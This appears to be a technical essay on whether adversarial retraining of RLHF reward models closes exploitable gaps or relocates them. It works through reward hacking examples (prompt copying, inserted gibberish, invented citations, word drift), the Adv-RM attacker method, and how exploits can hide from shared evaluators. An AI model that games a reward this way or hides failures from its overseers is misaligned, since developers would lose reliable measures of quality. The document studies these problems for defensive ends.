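# Measuring whether adversarial retraining closes reward-model gaps or relocates them

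## Reward models, their exploitable mistakes and adversarial retraining

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers of language models use one when they cannot check answers mechanically. They collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, train the reward model to predict those judgements, and then train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score only approximates what people want, so the policy can learn to produce bad answers that score well. One remedy is adversarial retraining, in which developers search for such answers, add them to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers, and train the reward model again. It is hard to tell whether this removes the reward model's mistakes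 or leaves different ones for the next policy to exploit, because both outcomes look the same on the answers used in the retraining.

Preference-trained reward models no longer dominate reinforcement learning for language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards checkable rewards, such as unit tests for code, and towards written rubrics that a judge model applies. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no checkable answer. Preference models are still used for open-ended work such as counselling and fiction, where much of what makes an answer good is hard to write down. They are also still used in general-purpose training. For example, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports scoring uncheckable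 tasks with a reward model trained on preference pairs.

### From comparisons to scores

Each item of training data holds a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that a person preferred, and the answer $y_l$ that the person rejected. Since the data contain comparisons and the reward model has to produce numbers, something must connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a statistical method for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

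$$\sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \text{where } d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma(d)\big].$$

For example, when a prompt asks why bread dough rises, an annotator prefers an answer about yeast and carbon dioxide to one that mentions only the warmth of the kitchen. If the reward model scores these answers 2.0 and 1.0, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is $\sigma(2.0 - 1.0) \approx 0.73$, and the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. In either case, a training step pushes the yeast answer's score up and the other answer's score down, with a strength proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice.

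The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer would change nothing, so a score has meaning only relative to other answers. The data also do little to constrain the scores of answers unlike any that the annotators compared, and the network has to extrapolate them. Even on familiar answers, the reward model may predict the right choice for a poor reason. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his RLHF textbook, Lambert points out that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. If annotators mostly preferred answers that were both correct and long, a network that rewards length will fit many of their choices about as well as one that rewards correctness.

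### Training a policy against the score

The policy starts as a language model that can already follow instructions. Call that starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy $\pi$ so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's answers, and the other term is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The KL distance is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the trained policy produces. It grows when the policy often gives answers that the starting policy would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for a given KL distance.

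According to Lambert's textbook, most RLHF implementations in 2026 use such a penalty. But recipes that train models to use tools increasingly leave it out. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert gives GLM-5 and the Kimi models as examples and links the change to checkable rewards, which he considers much less exploitable than reward models.

The same lecture derives the policy that maximises the penalised objective exactly:

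$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)},$$

where the denominator, a sum over all possible answers $y'$, only makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The formula contains no term for true quality, so an overrated answer gains as much as a good answer with the same score.

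### How optimisation finds the mistakes

An exploit is a response that a reward model scores highly despite its low true quality. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and found that it could give high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The model was then among the best performers on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models.

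Suppose the reward model gives 5 to an answer that copies the prompt and 1 to every ordinary answer, and the starting policy copies the prompt once in a thousand answers. Under the formula, the ideal policy copies the prompt about 5% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 75% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.25$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the policy's average score rises by about 3.0 points and the penalty is about 2.3, so the exploit produces a net gain. A stronger penalty would suppress the exploit, but it would equally suppress a real improvement that was just as rare at the start and scored just as well.

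Real training falls short of this ideal, reinforcing only answers that the policy samples. If a policy never copies the prompt, training will not teach it to, however highly the reward model would score copying. Whether a mistake is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

More generally, a score can be treated as true quality plus an error. Picking the highest-scoring answers therefore selects partly for quality and partly for upward errors, and the errors can matter more as selection becomes stricter. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes where the large errors lie. Early in training, a high score tends to go with real quality because the policy's answers still resemble those in the reward model's data. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in that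 data, where superficial features can dominate the score. The survey uses the term "reward hacking" for training that systematically shifts probability towards answers that maximise the score but do worse on the true objective.

Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising during training while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does score higher, even on new prompts, and the problem is what the score measures. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) made the effect measurable by using a fixed reward model in place of human judges.

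Training can produce exploits without anybody looking for them. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write short stories against a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. After 200 training steps, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model's score rose throughout, while the score on a separate creative-writing benchmark dropped from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. This complicates the definition of an exploit a little, because one story with "galactic" in it may be perfectly good. A reward model that scores stories one at a time cannot detect that they all share a word, so some exploits are visible only across many answers.

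Something similar happened in ChatGPT, where use of the word "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI traced the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. This is an example of reward hacking, but OpenAI does not specify what kind of model produced the signal, so it may or may not have been a Bradley–Terry model. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but a developer who still needs the reward model has to repair it.

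### The retraining loop

Bukharin and colleagues trace the idea of an adversarially trained reward model to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, who proposed searching for cases where the reward model and human annotators disagree but did not build such a system. Later versions differ in their details and share a common sequence:

1. An attacker searches for answers that the current reward model scores highly. The attacker can be a program that edits existing answers, a policy trained for the purpose, or an ordinary policy in the middle of RLHF.
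2. The developers filter what the attacker finds. Good answers score highly too, so they keep only those that some other judge rates as bad. That judge may be a person, a language model or (as in Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues) a second reward model that disagrees with the one under attack.
3. They pair each exploit with an acceptable answer to the same prompt and label the exploit as the worse of the two.
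4. They add these pairs to the original comparisons and train the reward model again with the Bradley–Terry loss, either from scratch or from its current weights.
5. They run the search again, this time against the retrained reward model, and continue until the attacker fails or the budget runs out.

One pass through the sequence is a round. The filter deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because an exploit that both the reward model and the second judge overrate never enters the training data. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, whose search can miss an answer if all the reward models involved overrate it.

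Labelling strongly affects the exploits that reach it. In the example above, the ordinary answer scored 1 and the copied prompt scored 5. Once the developers label the copied prompt as the worse answer, the reward model's predicted probability for the correct choice is $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.018$, and the loss on the pair is about 4.0, roughly thirteen times the loss on the bread pair. Retraining will raise the ordinary answer's score relative to the copied prompt's until their order reverses.

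It is uncertain what the reward model learns from the new pairs, because each label covers a whole answer and does not mark the fault in it. The model could learn that an answer must do more than restate the question, as the developers intend. It could instead learn only that verbatim copies are bad, and continue to overrate paraphrases of the prompt. Or it could learn too broad a rule and start marking down good answers that quote the question before replying to it. Any of these lessons would reduce its loss on the new pairs.

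### What repeated retraining might achieve

Iterated RLHF is a milder version of this loop and is already common. Developers collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, whether or not these are exploits, then retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines whether repeated retraining resolves overoptimisation, postpones it or repeats it in other forms. The same question applies more strongly to adversarial retraining, because developers choose the new data to target mistakes that an attacker has already found.

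A small extension of the example shows why the answer is easy to get wrong. Suppose the reward model also gives 4 to answers with a stretch of gibberish in the middle, and the starting policy produces these, like copied prompts, once in a thousand answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal policy copies the prompt in 68% of its answers and inserts gibberish in 9%. Now suppose retraining lowers the score of copied prompts from 5 to 0 and changes nothing else. Prompt copying almost disappears, but the share of answers with gibberish rises from 9% to 29%, because copied prompts no longer take up most of the probability. This happens even though the score for gibberish is unchanged. The retraining helps, since the two exploits together fall from 77% of answers to 29%, but a developer who tested only for prompt copying would report that the problem was gone.

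## What it means to close a gap or to relocate it

By the end of the gibberish example, the reward model had improved, but there was more gibberish. To describe such results clearly, we need to distinguish the mistakes a reward model contains from the chance that somebody finds them.

### The exploitable set

Let $g(x,y)$ be the gold score of an answer. The exploitable set of a reward model $r$ contains every answer that it scores well above the usual level for the prompt although the gold score is low:

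$$E_{a,b}(r) = \{(x,y) : r(x,y) - \bar r(x) \ge a \ \text{ and } \ g(x,y) \le b\}.$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the starting policy's answers to prompt $x$. The definition includes it because a raw score has no meaning on its own. In the running example, ordinary answers score about 1, so with $a = 2$ the set contains both copied prompts (score 5) and answers with gibberish (score 4). With $a = 3.5$ it contains only copied prompts. The thresholds therefore partly determine how many gaps a reward model has, and a developer should choose them before retraining.

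Retraining can also rescale all the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by $c$ has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by $c$. If retraining only halved every score, the exploitable set would look smaller at a fixed $a$, but a developer who then halved $\beta$ would get back the old policy with the same exploits. A fair comparison puts both reward models on a common scale, for example by dividing each model's scores by their spread on ordinary answers.

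How likely an attacker is to reach the set is a separate matter. For an attacker $A$ with search budget $B$, define

$$R_A(B) = \Pr[\,A \text{ finds an answer in } E_{a,b}(r) \text{ within budget } B\,].$$

The simplest attacker samples $n$ answers from a policy. If a fraction $p$ of that policy's answers lie in the set, the attacker succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The starting policy in the example copies the prompt or inserts gibberish in two of every thousand answers, so the attacker finds an exploit 18% of the time with 100 samples and 86% of the time with 1,000, even though the set is the same.

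*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) draws the same distinction for rewards from automatic checks. With a fixed checker, the set of wrong answers it accepts stays the same throughout training, while the policy's probability of producing them can rise or fall. Nobody can list the exploitable set of a real reward model, because there are too many possible answers. Researchers measure reach for a few attackers and infer the rest.

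### Five outcomes of retraining

Retraining closes a gap when reach falls for every relevant attacker at the budget that matters. In the prompt-copying case, paraphrases of the prompt would also have to stop working, and no other kind of bad answer could become easy to find.

Adversarial retraining can also leave exploits in place but make them harder to find. If an attacker needed 100 queries to find one before retraining and needs 10,000 now, the reward model is safer against anyone limited to 1,000. That protection lasts only as long as attackers can't make 10,000 queries.

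The attacker can also move to a gap that already existed, as the ideal policy did when it switched from copying to gibberish. Lamparth and colleagues analyse a related repair, in which a developer estimates how much the reward model relies on a feature such as length and subtracts that contribution from the score. They prove that, on the data used for the estimate, this leaves the reward model's reliance on every other feature unchanged. A policy trained against the corrected score can still exploit those other features more than before, because its answers differ from that data.

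Retraining may instead create a new gap by raising the scores of bad answers that the old reward model rated correctly. This can happen because the Bradley–Terry loss falls equally whether the exploit's score drops or the paired answer's score rises. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, found this problem when repairing hand-written reward functions for simulated tasks such as traffic control and insulin dosing. They compared a policy that exploited the reward with a mediocre reference policy. With the ordinary loss, the repaired reward wrongly gave higher scores to the reference policy's poor actions. They avoided this by adding loss terms that favour lowering the worse behaviour's score over raising the better one's. Adversarial retraining of a language reward model carries the same risk whenever the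 "acceptable" answer in a pair is not very good.

A correction can also overshoot. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. On prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the average strength of the correlation between score and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models all ended up with negative correlations, and three of these were stronger than the original correlations. These models seem to have switched from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter ones higher.

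Finally, the failure can move where the evaluator cannot see it. Moya and colleagues prove a strict version of this for automatic checkers. If the training record contains only the checker's verdicts, it has the same probability distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor that uses the record alone can tell the two situations apart. The same difficulty arises when a reward model and the judge that supplies the gold score overrate the same answers. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulations of societies patching exploited loopholes. Over 100 iterations in five environments, the number of discovered loopholes kept growing, and later outputs often kept the old exploit while looking more compliant with the wording of the patches. These patches were written constraints rather than new training data for a reward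 model, but an evaluator who checked only for compliance with their wording would have counted many of these exploits as fixed.

### Unchanged gaps and worse gaps

The use of an old gap is easy to confuse with the creation of a new one, because both make a rare exploit common. In the earlier example, gibberish became more common even though its score did not change, so a rise in frequency is not evidence that the reward model got worse.

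An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell closing a gap from relocating it. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens of answer. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes.

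Every run used the same reward model, and the length penalty didn't change which of two equally long answers scored higher. This suggests that the policy exploited a bias toward confident answers that the reward model already had. But the penalty also created a new incentive to leave out caveats. At 8 points per 100 tokens, deleting a 12-token caveat gains almost a full point. The experiment is good evidence that optimisation pressure moved, but it leaves open whether the gap was old or new. In an experiment that retrains the reward model, one could begin to answer that question by scoring the new exploits with the old model.

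Whether retraining leaves other gaps unchanged or makes them worse doesn't matter to a user who receives a confident wrong answer, but it affects what the developer should expect from another round. If the other gaps are unchanged, each round reduces the number of mistakes, even if many remain. If they get worse, further rounds may add mistakes as fast as they remove them, and the developer has to change the retraining method.

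### An invented example

The numbers in the following table are invented. Each decimal is the probability that an attacker with a fixed budget finds at least one exploit in a family, before retraining or after one of the five outcomes. A broad attacker searches all four families and succeeds if it finds an exploit in any of them. Assuming the searches are independent, its chance of success before retraining is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 1 \approx 78\%$. The developer retrains against copied prompts. In the "Hidden" column, the remaining exploits are invented citations that have become convincing enough for the evaluator to accept.

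| | Before | Closed | Costlier | Existing gap | New gap | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied prompts | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inserted gibberish | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Invented citations | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.44 |
| One-line answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Broad attacker, true success | 78% | 0% | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Broad attacker, measured success | 78% | 0% | 44% | 44% | 44% | 0% |
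| Copying attacker, measured success | 60% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who repeats only the copying attack sees its success rate fall from 60% to zero in four of the five outcomes. Testing with the broad attacker distinguishes the outcomes better, but a success rate of 44% still fits three of them and a rate of zero fits two. Measuring either rate more precisely would not help, because the outcomes differ in which exploits succeed and in what the evaluator misses.

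In the three outcomes with a measured rate of 44%, the reward model is equally well protected for now. An attacker who could repeat the whole search about 2.6 times would be back at 78% in each. But the next round of retraining would probably go differently among the three. Under "Existing gap", removing gibberish would leave only invented citations, at 20%. Under "New gap", the last round raised the success rate of one-line answers from zero to 30%, and the developer has little reason to assume that the next round won't do something similar.

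Developers use stopping rules of this kind. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a "hack agent" that probes reinforcement learning environments for weaknesses. The developers fixed what it found and reran it until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. The agent uncovered many exploits that the developers had not seen in training. These weaknesses were in task environments rather than a preference-trained reward model, but the same ambiguity applies. The agent may have stopped finding exploits because the gaps were closed, or because a remaining gap was one it does not search for or cannot reach within its budget.

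### Hackability over broad policy sets

One could avoid choosing thresholds and attackers by demanding that a better score never go with worse true quality, for any policy at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied this demand. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the average score that policy $\pi$ earns under the reward model, and $J_g(\pi)$ its average under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

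$$J_r(\pi) < J_r(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_g(\pi) > J_g(\pi').$$

If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

Being unhackable is a much stricter condition than ranking answers correctly. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with gold scores of 0, 2 and 3, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. It ranks every pair correctly, so its accuracy on comparisons is 100%. But a policy that gives the worst and best answers half the time each gets a higher average reward-model score than one that always gives the middle answer (1.5 against 1). Its average gold score is lower (1.5 against 2), so the rewards are hackable.

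Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. If $\Pi$ contains an open set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they order all the policies in $\Pi$ identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. "Open" means roughly that the set contains some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its probabilities. The proof relies on a policy's average reward being linear in how often it takes each action. If two non-constant linear functions never rank a pair of points in such a region in opposite orders, they must increase in the same direction, so they rank all points identically. For a single prompt, the reward model's score must therefore equal the gold score multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The result still holds if $\Pi$ includes only policies that score close to the maximum, because that set also contains an open set.

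The theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, and its conclusion fails for some smaller policy sets. In one of the paper's examples, a robot either cleans or skips each of three equally valuable rooms. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable over the robot's eight possible policies. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of policies, apart from degenerate cases, some non-trivial unhackable reward orders the policies differently from the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition, which rules out sets of policies whose action frequencies all lie on a single line. Neither version of this result implies that the reward model a developer has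 trained is unhackable.

Real language models fall somewhere between these cases. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can represent only a small subset of the possible probability distributions over answers. Because that subset contains no open set, the theorem does not strictly apply. It would still be surprising if a learned reward model were exactly unhackable over the policies that training can produce.

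The definition also counts every reversal, however small or hard to reach, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to actual hacking. They suggest ignoring reversals in which true quality changes by less than some $\varepsilon$. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies a similar idea to learned simulators, counting a reversal only if the margin between the two policies exceeds $\varepsilon$ in both the simulator and the real environment. In the three-answer example both margins are 0.5, so the reward model would pass at any larger tolerance.

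Exact closure over a broad set of policies would require an essentially perfect reward model, so any practical claim of closure is a matter of degree and has to state a set of policies or attackers, a budget and a tolerance. Even a mathematically sound guarantee can be very narrow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions that include noiseless comparisons, that their method produces an unhackable reward once the best policy stops changing between rounds, but the guarantee covers only the final policy and the reference policy.

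### Being right only near the current policy

This dependence on the policy can also count in favour of retraining. A reward model that overrates gibberish does no harm if no policy trained on it produces gibberish. It needs to be accurate only about answers that the current policy gives or might soon give, and developers can collect fresh comparisons as those answers change. On this view, a gap is effectively closed if retraining has moved it to answers the policy won't give. A less robust reward model requires more human labels during training, but the finished policy can still be good, and developers deploy the policy, not the reward model. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists updating the evaluator alongside the policy as one of three main approaches to reward hacking.

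Theory supports part of this argument. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that RLHF that trains on the policy's own samples can perform well even if the comparison data cover only some possible answers, provided the reward model's scores are bounded. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that covering the policies within a given KL distance of the starting policy never requires more than covering all policies.

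However, the neighbourhood can be large. The ideal policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the starting policy, so its KL distance is at most the gain in average score divided by $\beta$. If scores lie between $-5$ and $5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the limit is 20. Suppose one answer scores 5, all others score $-5$, and the starting policy gives the high-scoring answer once in 485 million attempts. Within that limit, this answer can make up half of the ideal policy's answers. Real training would almost certainly never sample it. Much of the protection therefore comes from limited search, and it weakens when a developer trains for longer or explores more widely.

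Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a more general case for continual retraining in *low stakes alignment*. If no small number of decisions matters much, a system can behave badly for a while after its inputs change, and retraining on the new data will correct it before it does much harm. Let $\rho$ be the largest loss that one decision can cause, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before retraining catches up, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of $\rho k \sqrt{T}$, so that the average loss per decision shrinks over time. Such bounds are provable for simple (convex) learning problems, and Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but cannot prove it. He also assumes a good training objective and systems that cannot quickly corrupt their own training. For a reward model,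 the first assumption requires correct labels on the policy's newest answers, so the argument does not cover exploits that the evaluator cannot see.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR AI, is less optimistic and rates reinforcement learning on a learned reward model as highly exposed to exploitation. The policy may have only a moderate ability to exploit the reward model, but training directly rewards it for doing so. The disagreement is partly about speed. Human labelling can keep up with the policy if correcting one exploit teaches the reward model to recognise a whole family of similar ones, but it may fall behind if most exploits need their own correction.

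Longer training gives mixed results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained policies on their repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Performance held or improved in traffic control and in a simulation of pandemic lockdowns. In the insulin task, it eventually deteriorated, so that reward still contained a mistake that the shorter training had not exposed. Wolf and colleagues found a related pattern in iterated RLHF for language models. They compared the distribution of scores from each round's reward model with that of the gold scores, and in all four rounds the mismatch grew again once the policy had moved far from its starting point. It grew fastest in the first round, which suggests that retraining widened the region in which the reward model could be trusted, but that the region still had a limit.

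Training other policies on a repaired reward is a harder test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reliably trained new policies on their repaired rewards from different random seeds, but used the same task and training method. Lamparth and colleagues prove that changing the starting policy can determine whether a correction helps or harms. They construct four starting policies and apply the same reward model and correction to each. Every score computed on a fixed test set is identical in the four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward, but the policies end up different. One improves cleanly, one improves but also shifts towards another bias, one shifts to another bias without improving, and one gets worse because the correction removed too much. The construction uses a simplified mathematical setting, so it shows that such cases are possible but not how common they are.

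The local argument is therefore strongest when a developer uses a reward model for one training run of known length and then discards it. If the developer publishes the reward model or keeps it for the next generation of policies, it will be used with starting policies that nobody tested it against, and some of them may often give answers that the first policy almost never gave.

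## When the attack used in retraining stops working

The most direct test of a retrained reward model is to run the same attack on it again. If the attack now fails, retraining has changed something, and developers may conclude that the gaps are closed. Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, stops retraining when the attack fails. Their experiments are detailed enough to judge how much such a failure proves.

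### How Adv-RM finds exploits

The attacker in Adv-RM is a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learns to write exploits through reinforcement learning. Let $r_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack (the target) and $r_2$ the score from the second reward model that serves as Adv-RM's judge, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $T(x)$ be the target's average score for the starting policy's answers to prompt $x$. The attacker's reward is

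$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x), \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less reward than one above it. The attacker therefore has to reach the threshold on the target's score first, and can then gain most by writing answers that the second model scores low. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$, so lowering the second model's score by one point increases the attacker's reward about as much as raising the target's score by ten.

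Rewarding disagreement alone would not have been enough, because the attacker could have settled on good answers that both models scored highly, but one scored even higher. In one test, the full method succeeded on 93% of prompts, compared with 16% when the reward weighted the two models equally and 0% when it had no threshold.

A filter then selects the exploits for retraining. It keeps an answer if the target scores it above $T(x)$ and if $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting policy's answers. If that quantity were normally distributed, about one in forty of the starting policy's answers would exceed this cut-off. The cut-off is high because disagreement between the two models is informative about quality only when it is large. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 among the starting policy's answers and −0.70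 among the attacker's.

For the preferred answer in each new comparison, the developers choose a response from the starting policy that the target reward model scores above that policy's average. No person checks these labels. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and they stopped.

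### Results before and after retraining

The cleanest results come from a synthetic setting in which a large reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, supplied the gold scores. Bukharin and colleagues used it to label a set of comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. The target and the second model had the same base model and training data, and differed only in the random order of that data.

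An attack met the standard criterion if the target scored its answer higher than another answer that had a higher gold score. The strict criterion required a target score above the average for ordinary answers and a gold score more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average for ordinary answers. Adv-RM met both criteria on all 128 test prompts. A policy trained for too long against the target met the standard criterion on 7.6% of the prompts and the strict one on 1.3%.

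Adv-RM also worked against three large published reward models and exposed a different weakness in each. Besides the prompt copying in Skywork's model, it showed that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward could give high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to answers without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on each model, although the results from judge models were sometimes very different. Bukharin and colleagues did not retrain these three models. Their retraining experiments used 8-billion-parameter reward models, so the attack's eventual failure was observed only in those smaller models.

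Exploits seldom carried over from one large model to another. They transferred weakly when the Skywork model was involved and not at all between the two Nemotron models. In the synthetic setting, the attacker could find answers that separated two reward models trained on the same data in a different order. Replaying old exploits is therefore a poor test of adversarial retraining, since retraining with a new random seed and no adversarial examples would probably make some of those exploits fail too. Adv-RM avoids this problem by searching for new exploits in each round.

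Retraining also helped the policies. With human preference data, policies trained on the Adv-RM reward model stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic setting, the best gold score improved only slightly, and most of the benefit came from the score not falling later.

Ordinary accuracy barely changed. The RewardBench score rose from 83.29 to 83.99, gaining almost three points on difficult conversations and losing about one point on easy ones. A developer who looked only at this benchmark would hardly notice that the reward model had become much harder to attack.

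The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Training an attacker takes about 192 GPU-hours and training a reward model about 32, so each round uses about as much compute as another complete RLHF run. Policies did best when the reward model's data included about 1,000 adversarial pairs and got worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the exploits were too similar to one another and that the reward model overfitted to them. If they are right, the attacker was sampling only a small part of the exploitable set.

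### Why the attacker might fail

If the attack stops working after retraining, the gaps may have closed. The failure is some evidence of this, because the attacker succeeded on nearly every prompt before retraining and could search again and adapt to each new reward model. But the attack would also fail if the attacker's objective steered it away from the remaining exploits, if both reward models overrated the same answers, or if the search was too short.

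The table shows how the objective can trap an attacker. The scores are invented, with $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0.

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that only the target overrates | 2 | −2 | 22 |
| Exploit that both models overrate | 4 | 1 | −6 |
| Slightly dull answer | 0.1 | −0.2 | 2.1 |

An ordinary policy would learn the exploit that both models overrate, since it has the highest target score. The Adv-RM attacker gets more reward for the dull answer than for that exploit. Once retraining has removed the exploit in the top row, the attacker's reward gives it no incentive to switch to the one below, even if it comes across it many times.

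The second model's low scores largely determine which answers enter the new data as bad examples, so retraining teaches the new reward model to agree with the second model about them. Because the attack depends on disagreement between the two models, retraining makes it more likely to stop working while the target still makes mistakes.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of attacks an attacker tries. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained attackers to elicit harmful answers from a chat model. As their success rate rose, the variety of their attacks fell to about 62% of its initial level.

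A better search cannot fix the deeper problem of mistakes that both reward models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores of a group of judges cannot reveal an error common to all of them. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus that judge's error, so if true quality were one point lower and every judge's error one point higher, the scores would be the same. If two reward models both give 2 to an answer with an invented citation, they may be right about a good answer or equally wrong about a bad one. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the group, or an assumption about how the judges err.

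Shared errors are common. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained policies against the combined scores of five reward models, each built on a separately pretrained language model. On a dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were in list format. After training, roughly half the answers were in that format, both for the policy trained on the combined score and for policies trained on three of the individual models. Reward models that shared a pretrained base made even more similar mistakes, and the two models in Adv-RM's synthetic setting shared one. Choosing a second model from another developer should help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between language models with the same developer or base architecture. It also found higher correlations among more accurate models,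 so replacing the second model with a more accurate one may make the problem worse.

A short search can produce the same result. Suppose retraining reduces the frequency of a family of exploits in the attacker's early answers from one in 100 to one in 100,000. An attacker that samples 10,000 answers would almost certainly have found one of these exploits before retraining, but now has about a 10% chance. The attack then usually fails, even though the reward model would still give the exploits a high score.

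### A precedent in image classification

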